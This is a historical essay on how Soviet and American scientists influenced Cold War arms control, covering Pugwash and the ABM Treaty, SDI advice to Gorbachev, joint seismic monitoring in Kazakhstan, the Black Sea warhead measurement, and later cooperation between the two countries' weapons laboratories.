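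The American electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented this case at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Von Hippel, an American physicist who worked closely with Soviet colleagues, wrote in his 1989 article *Arms Control Physics* that Americans also argued in discussions that year that the systems would not work against a determined opponent. The Soviet scientists were hard to convince. Their government called for complete disarmament, and the American argument assumed that both countries would keep enough weapons to destroy each other. Topchiev had met similar reasoning in 1959, when he forwarded a paper by Szilard to the Central Committee. He advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union and called part of it a "cynical price list of cities".

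Topchiev died in 1962, and Mikhail Millionshchikov later led the Soviet group. Rani's 2022 case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, finds that the leader of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who met him before and after credited informal meetings in between. They were hardly neutral, but the change fits what other Soviet participants later said in public.

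The most important of the smaller meetings were those of the Soviet–American Disarmament Study group (SADS), which Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led on the American side from 1964. In 1960 the Soviet delegates had singled Doty out in their report as someone who repeatedly provoked disputes. SADS grew out of the private talks that Szilard had wanted, which took place in Moscow that December, after the conference. The group met in the two countries in turn, and its members included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. Unlike the large conferences, it could spend days on a single subject and return to it with the same people. Rani concludes that the extra contact was crucial, and that it depended on acquaintances the scientists had made at Pugwash.

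For some time none of this seemed to affect Soviet policy. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained why missile defences would feed the arms race. Kosygin angrily rejected the argument and insisted that defence was moral and offence immoral. Three years after Udaipur, he had now heard the scientists' case from the American government and was unmoved, or at least unwilling to concede it in public.

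Later that year, a leading Soviet scientist at a Pugwash conference spoke in favour of limiting ABMs, while a military member of the delegation opposed it. Political leaders learned of the disagreement. Soviet officials attended a SADS meeting in December, and in 1968 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate on both offensive and defensive missiles. Formal talks opened in November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

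### Why Moscow changed its mind

Political scientists have offered two influential accounts of how the idea spread. In 1992 Emanuel Adler used the case to develop the concept of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and remedies and whose advice officials draw on. In his account, American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control at home, their government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and the theory then spread to the Soviet Union. Kraft and Sachse note that Adler compared Pugwash to a "switchboard" through which experts made and maintained connections. On this account, the dialogue carried an idea that one government already supported or soon would, and did not have to persuade two governments from nothing.

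Matthew Evangelista of Cornell University concludes in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that international networks of activists and scientists sometimes played a crucial part in encouraging moderate Soviet policies. Because the Soviet Union was a closed society, its leaders had few independent sources of information, so people who could bring them foreign ideas were unusually valuable. The concentration of power made the leaders hard to reach, but it also meant that few people had to be convinced. Millionshchikov and his colleagues worked with Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, whom the leaders respected and consulted.

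Soviet leaders could have signed the treaty for other reasons, without accepting the scientists' theory. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and performed poorly, and engineers doubted that a better one would work. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Kosygin both wanted an agreement with Washington for its own sake. The United States had also approved an ABM system in 1969, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to stop a competition that American industry might win.

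Rani checked each step of Evangelista's argument. There is strong evidence that the meetings changed some Soviet scientists' minds and built trust between individuals. The evidence is weak on whether those scientists would have changed their minds anyway, and on whether they then persuaded their government. They certainly had access to Soviet leaders, but there is hardly any record of what they told them. Soviet officials did come to use the American argument in negotiations, perhaps because they believed it, or perhaps because they found it a convenient way to talk to Americans.

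Soviet citizens could also encounter the idea of limiting missile defence outside Pugwash. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, did not attend the conferences, yet in July 1967 he wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept such limits. Evangelista replies that the Soviet citizens who reached this view on their own were unusually independent people. That is fair in Sakharov's case, but his letter also shows that the argument was circulating in Moscow by other routes.

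Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders already regarded ABMs as useless and would have signed regardless, and that they still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to give it up. Rani nevertheless calls the case a "big win" for Track II diplomacy. One reader of the study reasonably objected that these judgements are hard to reconcile. An even chance that a series of private meetings made a decisive difference would be impressive, but it does not establish that they did. It is safer to say that by 1968 Moscow had a group of respected people who understood the case for restraint, and that the leaders had their own reasons to listen.

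Rani doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race, since the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972 and neither country was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. The more important benefit may have been political, since the treaty was part of the first bilateral arms control agreement between the superpowers and made later negotiations easier.

### Gorbachev's scientists

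Relations worsened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the US National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control the following year. Its members, several of whom had advised American presidents, began regular private meetings with a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. This time it was the Soviet scientists who argued against missile defence, with help from American critics of SDI.

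Two months after Reagan's speech, leading members of the Soviet Academy founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, chaired it. He worked with Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a specialist on American military policy. They studied how the Soviet Union should respond to SDI and concluded that it did not need to copy the programme, because it could overwhelm or confuse the defences with decoys and extra warheads for a small fraction of the system's cost. Soviet defence industries, by contrast, had an interest in a large Soviet space weapons programme.

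This advice mattered more after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, because he listened to Velikhov and Sagdeev. Von Hippel observed at the time that the contacts physicists had made in a less promising period had taken on new significance. But Gorbachev did not follow the logic of the advice at first. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles on condition that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

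In February 1987 Soviet and foreign scientists met at a large peace forum in Moscow. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile two months earlier, argued there that SDI would never work against a well-armed opponent and that the Soviet Union should stop linking missile cuts to it. On 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles. This led to the December 1987 treaty that eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Moscow continued to link cuts in long-range missiles to SDI until 1989.

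Gorbachev was getting the same advice from elsewhere, so the forum may not have been decisive, despite the timing. Three days before the announcement, his adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev urged him in a memorandum to separate the issues, mainly for political reasons. Yakovlev wrote it after a group of prominent Americans visited Moscow, including Kissinger, by then a private citizen, so unofficial contacts played some part here too. Gorbachev also had a military motive, because the treaty would remove American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

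Many conservatives in the United States give the credit to Reagan's hard line. In a review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) calls this view an ingredient of "conservative mythology". Pressure from SDI may well have helped persuade Gorbachev to negotiate, but it does not explain why he stopped insisting on limits to the programme. A leader who thought SDI would work had good reason to keep insisting on them. The scientists had given Gorbachev grounds to think it would not work, a more specific contribution than any they can claim for the 1963 treaty. However, he could have reached the same view from his own engineers, and he acted on it only when a separate deal suited him.

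### What the archives can show

Evangelista worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Central Committee and the foreign ministry after the Soviet Union collapsed. There was "not as much there as one might hope", according to notes of an interview in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). One of the most useful documents he found was a report by Millionshchikov on fifteen years of Pugwash. But Millionshchikov wrote it in 1972 to persuade the government to keep supporting the Soviet group, so he had good reason to make the group's influence sound large.

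Western participants had similar motives. In July 1964 the newsletter of Pugwash (1964) stated that there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 proposal by Gromyko at the United Nations, under which the superpowers would keep a small number of missiles during disarmament. The British physicist Patrick Blackett had discussed such a minimum deterrent at a Pugwash conference shortly before Gromyko made the proposal. This timing makes the claim possible, but it would take a Soviet document or a credible Soviet witness to make it probable.

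Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which officials made policy and may also have influenced policy directly, but they warn that many of the relevant records are still classified. Earlier histories, many of them by participants, portrayed the scientists as rising above the Cold War. Newer research by Kraft and colleagues and by Lüscher describes people who remained tied to their governments and were useful partly for that reason.

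The scientists also disagreed among themselves. Japanese members of Pugwash wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and objected in the 1960s when American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as the starting point for discussion. By then the leading figures had moved somewhat away from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which hoped to end war altogether. To get governments to listen, they worked on problems that governments already recognised and gave up much of the original ambition.

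In 1995 Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics and, in the longer run, to eliminate them. The award made Pugwash better known, but the committee did not have to show that Pugwash had caused any treaty. The citation also describes Rotblat's aims better than it describes the ABM Treaty, the agreement Pugwash has the strongest claim to have influenced. Evangelista and colleagues point out that the Americans wanted to limit missile defences so that each country could still threaten the other with devastating retaliation.

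## Joint verification experiments in the Soviet Union, 1986–1989

In July 1986 American seismologists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, set up instruments in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. They did so under an agreement between the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American officials had argued for years that nobody could reliably check compliance with a ban on underground nuclear tests, and they accused the Soviet Union of breaking the existing limit on the size of tests. The scientists hoped that measurements on Soviet soil would settle both arguments. Three years later the same two organisations measured the radiation from a Soviet nuclear warhead.

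### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Detecting an underground explosion is fairly easy. In July 1985 instruments in Norway picked up a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton (the energy of 250 tons of TNT) from 3,800 kilometres away. It is harder to show that a tremor came from a bomb, as the test ban negotiators had found before 1963. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other and produce strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it produces mainly compressional waves. The difference is clear in large events but less so in small ones. Chemical explosions at mines and quarries also produce seismic signals much like those of small nuclear tests.

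A government could try to hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This puts less stress on the surrounding rock and can make the low-frequency signal about 70 times weaker, an effect seismologists call decoupling. A government could also fire a small bomb just after an earthquake. In September 1979 a Norwegian array recorded a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan while waves from a distant earthquake were still arriving. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces the recordings, in which the earthquake hides the explosion at the frequencies seismologists normally used, but the explosion stands out at higher ones. High-frequency waves fade faster with distance, which was a good reason to want stations inside the Soviet Union.

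In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment reported to the US Congress that stations outside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor tests above 10 kilotons. Most experts believed that a good network inside the country could lower that threshold to about 5 kilotons, if a treaty also limited the opportunities for decoupling. There was no convincing evidence that anyone could identify a decoupled test below 1 or 2 kilotons. Opponents of a complete ban therefore had a real objection, although its weight depended on how much a country could gain from such small tests.

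A government that kept to a test moratorium could still be suspected of breaking it. On 1 August 1986, during a Soviet moratorium, a tremor occurred near the country's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Records from stations in the region did not show its cause. According to Smith, in *Geosciences*, British researchers used records from more distant stations to show that it was an earthquake, but they did not publish this until 1989.

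### From magnitude to yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 already prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they were complying with it. Stations around the world could easily detect and identify an explosion that large, but there was disagreement about its exact yield, which seismologists had to infer from the strength of the seismic waves.

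They measured the first compressional waves at many stations and averaged the results to get a body-wave magnitude. They then converted the magnitude into a yield with this formula:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*Y*)

Here *m* is the body-wave magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. Seismologists find the constants *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield. Most of the American data came from Nevada, where the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk absorbs far less, so an explosion of the same yield produces a higher magnitude there.

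Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published constants for both sites. With these constants, a magnitude of 6.1 leads to very different yields:

| Test site | *a* | *b* | log₁₀(*Y*) at magnitude 6.1 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69 | about 490 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20 | about 160 kilotons |

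For a Soviet test of this magnitude, the Nevada formula would give a yield more than three times the limit, while the local formula would give one close to it. The same error had occurred in the United States in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

### The accusations of cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet yields well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the calculation needed a correction for the difference between the sites. But they chose one only about half as large as the data suggested, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). They accepted a greater risk of false alarms to make sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests.

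Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units and the correct one for Semipalatinsk at 0.4 or more. In the example above, subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula gives about 280 kilotons, while subtracting 0.4 gives about 160. An error of 0.2 could therefore make a test near the limit look almost twice the permitted size. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

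Conservatives suspected that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid challenging Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* made this argument and added that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. The correction was convenient, but the Alaskan test had shown the need for one twelve years earlier. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, but they thought that small errors in the method could explain the excess. Van der Vink and Paine likewise found that the highest readings fell within the scatter expected from tests of 150 kilotons or less. The evidence did not support the accusation that the Soviets had exceeded the limit, though it could not prove that every test was legal.

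Officials also misused the uncertainty in yield estimates. American seismic estimates were supposedly accurate to within a factor of two, so Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing that small, and about the same chance of appearing larger than 600, so no government could plan to cheat by relying on the error. Analysts could also reduce the uncertainty by combining measurements of different kinds of waves. With *n* independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is 2^(1/√*n*), or about 1.5 for three methods.

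The other remedy was to calibrate the measurements by recording explosions of known yield at the Soviet site and using them to find the right constants. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data once both countries had ratified it. The United States delayed ratification, partly because senators doubted that the country could measure Soviet yields, so the data did not arrive until June 1988. Soviet secrecy made matters worse. According to *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko 2018), a Russian history of the monitoring project, censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of the Western journals in Soviet libraries, even articles that defended the Soviet Union.

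### The agreement of May 1986

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined. That October, Gorbachev's adviser Velikhov proposed at a conference in Copenhagen that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission," he said. In practice he needed Gorbachev's approval, because the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built the bombs both opposed agreements with Washington on monitoring tests.

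The plan was developed at a workshop that Velikhov organised with von Hippel in Moscow in May 1986. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, proposed three jointly run stations around each country's main test site. Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado who had designed a similar system, also attended. Velikhov obtained official approval over a weekend and signed the agreement on 28 May with Adrian DeWind, NRDC's chairman.

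NRDC, an environmental group founded by lawyers, had no seismologists, but it could raise money, hire specialists and act without waiting for the government. It recruited a team under Jonathan Berger and James Brune at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California and expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. The Academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth supplied the Soviet seismologists.

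The Americans reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. They could not enter the test site, but their hosts gave them geological data and a choice of locations nearby. The two teams picked Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, which formed a triangle around the test site, 200 to 300 kilometres from it. They wanted solid crystalline rock and as little noise as possible from traffic and industry. The teams first used portable instruments, then in 1987 replaced them with more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less surface noise.

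### Washington's reaction

According to an essay on the website *Environmental Ethics*, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called the project "an absurd ... private excursion", and the government halved its funding for Archambeau's unrelated research. When Soviet seismologists came in November 1986 to choose locations around the Nevada test site, the State Department would not let them enter Nevada, so they had to choose from a distance.

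NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) explains that the administration had offered the visiting seismologists access on the condition that they watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring method that Reagan preferred. In this method, technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method cannot detect a secret test because it requires preparation at the exact site of the explosion. Moscow replied that these seismologists were the wrong people for such a demonstration.

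Van der Vink and Paine argue that some officials liked CORRTEX because it drew attention away from a complete ban. Paine worked for NRDC, so he was not a neutral judge, but a Pentagon official who had recently left office said much the same in 1988. OTA also concluded that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods. The government was divided, however. NRDC reported "quiet encouragement" from some officials, and DeWind's contacts in the administration helped speed up the export permits.

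On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. This was the first binding moratorium the House had adopted, but the Senate did not agree, and negotiators dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit. When the House voted, the seismologists had been in Kazakhstan for only a month and had produced no results that could have changed anyone's mind about the science. NRDC attributed the vote to moderates who saw the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing.

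### What the instruments recorded

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987 and restricted the project. The Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests, and a new agreement that June provided for moving all three stations. The project therefore could not record the explosions in dispute, so the teams used chemical explosions of known size instead.

In September 1987 Soviet engineers set off two nine-ton charges near Karaganda, west of the test site, and a 20-ton charge at the site. Three American congressmen and a group of reporters came to watch. Khalturin and colleagues list magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1 for the nine-ton shots, whereas the Semipalatinsk formula predicts 2.9 and the Nevada formula only 2.3. The Semipalatinsk formula fits far better, though the comparison is rough because seismologists derived both formulas from much larger explosions. The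 20-ton shot broke through to the surface and registered only 2.7, which shows that the signal also depends heavily on how engineers bury the charge.

OTA printed a recording of one of these shots from 255 kilometres away. The signal is clear, although waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time. Amramina and Pilipenko describe what is almost certainly the same episode, though they call the explosion nuclear. In their account, the pen began to move two minutes before the scheduled time, and many of those present thought the charge had gone off early. H. Eissler, a seismologist from San Diego, quickly recognised the signal as a distant earthquake.

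The matching American stations, at Deep Springs in California and at Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada, began operating in early 1988. Soviet engineers had worried that their recording equipment was behind the Americans', so a design bureau in Soviet Georgia built a new digital station. A Soviet team installed an improved recording system beside the American one at Deep Springs. In April the partners fired three ten-ton charges more than 100 kilometres from the Nevada test site.

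The recordings confirmed that waves weakened much less in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An explosion at Semipalatinsk should produce waves more than twice as large as those from an explosion of the same yield in Nevada, measured at the same distance. On the logarithmic magnitude scale, that is a difference of more than 0.3 units, which is larger than the official correction of 0.2. Three stations a few hundred kilometres away could detect explosions as small as 0.01 kilotons and locate them to within three to five kilometres.

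Detection at one quiet site did not prove that a network could monitor the whole Soviet Union, and OTA noted that experts still disagreed about how far they could generalise from the data. Seismologists could also learn little from a ten-ton charge about how to distinguish a small nuclear test from a mining blast. The chemical shots alone did not settle the accusations of cheating. Seismologists used measurements of nuclear explosions from the governments' Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 when they concluded that Semipalatinsk tests had stayed within the limit.

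Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists had already known most of the results, including the difference between the two sites. The project's value lay in demonstrating these results to politicians, but it had little effect on the Reagan administration. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union. A year later the administration said that such stations would serve "no practical purpose", even as it complained that seismologists had too little data. It also kept accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Bush administration softened the accusation only in February 1990, when it said that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

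### The warhead on the *Slava*

Cochran and Velikhov discussed their next experiment on a flight home from Nevada in 1988. Sea-launched cruise missiles had become an obstacle in the strategic arms talks. The nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical, and American negotiators said that inspectors could not tell them apart without intrusive methods. Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a radiation detector could find a warhead, and one had claimed a range of kilometres. A joint American and Soviet study put the range at tens of metres for an unshielded weapon (Fetter, Frolov et al., *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, 1990).

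Before spending $70,000 on detectors, Cochran telephoned Velikhov to make sure there would be a real warhead to measure. Yuli Khariton, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory, objected strenuously, but Gorbachev ordered the navy to provide one. Cochran (2011) tells this story in *The Black Sea Experiment*, having heard it through von Hippel. On 5 July 1989 the scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. Their hosts told them that one launcher held a nuclear-armed cruise missile and that there were no other nuclear weapons on board.

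The teams tried seven detectors. Three portable ones added little to the main American instrument, and the other four gave mixed results:

| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | On the launcher, about 0.7 metres from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter | About 70 metres away | Detected neutrons from plutonium |
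| Soviet gamma-ray detector on another ship | Alongside the cruiser | Picked up radioactivity in the cruiser's steel but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope | On shore | Detected nothing, though it had reportedly located the warhead from 12 metres in port |

Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a germanium detector can measure precisely enough to identify the isotope. A KGB officer was there to enforce a ten-minute limit, but the Americans prolonged their setup and collected data for 24 minutes. They counted about 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 above an empty launcher next to it and 11 on the open deck. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that they could have identified the uranium and plutonium from about four metres away.

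Inspectors would therefore need to come very close, or use neutron detectors like the helicopter's. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes that system, which the Soviet Navy called "Sovietnik". Soviet scientists later told Cochran that the navy had already used it to spy on American ships. None of the instruments could overcome deliberate concealment, since a crew could heavily shield a missile or store warheads where inspectors could not go. The experiment showed that scientists could confirm a warhead where their hosts said there was one, which is much easier than proving that a ship carries none.

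It also raised the question of how much a measurement reveals about a warhead. The Americans concluded that such short readings would not reveal sensitive design details, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California later compared the readings with a library of American designs and worked out the warhead's general type. Cochran thought this did no harm to Soviet security, but a weapons laboratory could reasonably worry about what a rival might learn from longer or repeated measurements.

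### The effect on Soviet inspection policy

Soviet leaders had resisted foreign inspectors since the 1950s, so allowing American scientists to bring instruments into Kazakhstan was a striking change. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, whom Amramina and Pilipenko cite, sees the seismic project as a chance for Gorbachev to show Washington that he was serious about arms control. A private project suited this purpose because Gorbachev could open a closed area without conceding anything in a negotiation and tighten the terms later, as Moscow did when testing resumed.

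The scientists' influence on the wider change in policy is harder to establish. In September 1986, two months after the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises in a European agreement that diplomats had been negotiating since 1984. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also included inspections. Gorbachev had decided to open up before the seismic project and the warhead measurement, and neither could have happened without that decision. The scientists gave him something specific to agree to, and showed sceptics in his government that foreigners could take measurements near a secret site without causing a disaster.

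Openness sometimes confirmed American suspicions. After the explosions of September 1987, Velikhov took the visiting congressmen to see an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the US government said violated the 1972 missile defence treaty. The US government had feared that the radar would direct a missile defence, but the visitors judged that it was for early warning and unsuitable for that role. Its location still broke the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989.

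A June 1990 protocol on nuclear testing finally allowed on-site inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the country conducting a test. The Black Sea experiment had no comparable result. Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell that both navies move their tactical nuclear weapons ashore, and Powell replied in December 1989 that nobody had found an effective way to verify such a move. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove these weapons from surface ships without a treaty or joint verification.

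The seismic project had more lasting results. IRIS, a consortium of American universities, reached its own agreement with the Academy in 1988, once it was clear that Moscow would accept foreign stations. The US Geological Survey was a partner. By 1993 the IRIS programme had 11 stations running across the former Soviet Union.

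## Cooperation between US and Russian weapons laboratories

In August 1988, while the private seismic stations were still running, Soviet weapons scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada. A month later American weapons scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk. The two governments ordered and paid for this exchange, so it was not Track II. But some of the scientists who met through it later ran joint physics experiments, and then protected the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the Soviet weapons programme had left behind.

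### The Joint Verification Experiment

The US and Soviet governments could not agree on how to check the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Washington wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that relies on a cable placed near the bomb, and Moscow wanted seismic measurements. Don Eilers, who helped develop CORRTEX at Los Alamos National Laboratory, took part in the talks in Geneva. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of the laboratory's staff published in *Los Alamos Science*, he recalls that for a year and a half the delegations mostly looked at one another across the table.

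In December 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to try the methods on real explosions. Each country would set off one bomb at its own test site, and teams from both would measure the yield. The American test cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*. The Soviet hosts invited the American team to bring its own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk.

The scientists first took rock samples from the planned explosion site and measured how shock waves passed through them. They used the results to model the rock, then used the model to calculate the yield from the shock wave that the cables recorded. Some feared that the two countries' models would give different answers, but the teams' rock measurements agreed closely when they compared them in July 1988. The teams' yield calculations for both explosions also matched well.

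A cable so close to a bomb can also pick up signals that reveal the bomb's design. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were fast enough to record such signals, which the agreement did not allow. Eilers thought Mikhailov only wanted to show that Soviet technology was good. The two teams later designed devices together to keep secret information out of the cables. This work helped complete the treaty's verification rules, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

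The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the project as the first opportunity for scientists from the rival weapons laboratories to meet and work together, though a few had met before. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii, both specialists in very strong magnetic fields, had known of each other since 1965 and met at a conference in Siberia in 1982. Fowler learned only in 1989 that Pavlovskii worked in a secret weapons city. The experiment brought many more people together for months to work on a shared task. Mikhailov told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that it made a difference to be able to "place faces at those targets".

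### From visits to contracts

Soviet scientists pushed hardest for further cooperation. One of them proposed joint underground physics experiments while the 1988 project was still under way, and Pavlovskii sent Fowler a written offer the next year. In 1990 Soviet scientists invited Americans to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two cities, absent from Soviet maps, where the Soviet Union designed its nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos since 1986, admitted that the Americans were slower to respond because they suspected the Soviets of only wanting intelligence. In December 1990 Los Alamos sent a plan for cooperation to the White House, where officials were busy with the Gulf War, and heard nothing for about nine months.

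On 16 December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the US energy secretary, James Watkins, asked the directors of the American laboratories how to keep Soviet weapons scientists from leaving for countries such as Iran and Iraq. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, suggested asking the directors of the Russian institutes, and Watkins replied, "Why don't you?" The Russian directors visited Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore in February 1992. Later that month Hecker and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, flew to Russia.

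At Chelyabinsk-70 the scientists drew up a list of joint projects, which the Americans signed on condition that nothing was binding until Washington approved. Watkins approved the basic science almost at once, but projects on nuclear materials or weapons safety needed a slower review by several government agencies. In Moscow the decision was up to Mikhailov, who had become minister of atomic energy. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, a review of Hecker's book on the programme, credits Mikhailov with giving the Russian scientists "crucial top cover".

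Steve Younger, who organised the first projects at Los Alamos, went through the Russians' proposals and crossed out whatever was classified or too sensitive. The Department of Energy supported the work but provided no money, so Los Alamos used its own research budget. Because some people in Washington feared the money would support Russian weapons work, the laboratory paid only for finished work, though it did not track how the Russians spent it.

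Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first contracts in October 1992. The experiments used generators in which explosives compress a magnetic field to produce a very large pulse of current or a very strong field. Los Alamos agreed to pay $100,000 for a test of a large generator at Arzamas-16 and the same amount for five of Pavlovskii's generators. A decade earlier, Los Alamos had spent almost $300,000 to copy one of them from published papers.

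The teams fired the large generator in September 1993. In October they used Pavlovskii's design at Los Alamos to find the magnetic field at which a high-temperature superconductor stops superconducting.

The Americans had nearly lost their partners by paying late. In August 1993 Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, told Younger that his staff were not being paid regularly and could not buy medical supplies for their children. Belugin said they would have to do something else if America would not help. Younger told Senator Pete Domenici, who warned the Senate that the United States was driving the Russians "into the hands of the Chinese". Congress then voted $35 million for industrial projects with former Soviet weapons scientists. In January 1994 Hecker and Belugin signed a general contract worth up to $2 million, under which a new project could start with a two-page order.

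### Protecting and counting nuclear material

Soviet nuclear sites had relied on fences, surveillance and fear of punishment. They kept detailed paper records of their plutonium and uranium, but nobody checked the records. Managers set aside surplus plutonium in case they needed it later, and sometimes lost track of it. Guards could probably keep outsiders away, but a site might never notice a theft by one of its own workers.

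The US government had been trying to help since 1992 through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress had created to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme's work on nuclear materials was going badly. The Pentagon wanted to spend the money on American goods, and Russian officials would not admit to any weakness. But the meetings brought together Mark Mullen of Los Alamos and Sergei Zykov of Arzamas-16. At a seminar in October 1992, Mullen sketched a computerised accounting system on a paper napkin, and they began to discuss how to build one.

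In the spring of 1994 Charles Curtis, a new under secretary at the Department of Energy, faced criticism in Congress over reported thefts of nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. Hecker proposed that the laboratories address the problem directly, and Curtis found $2 million for the work. Younger telephoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, and got Russian approval after a weekend of calls.

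Hecker and Belugin signed six contracts that June. During the visit, Hecker asked how Belugin knew nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen, because the consequences would be grave. Hecker kept asking until Belugin conceded that it was "a problem."

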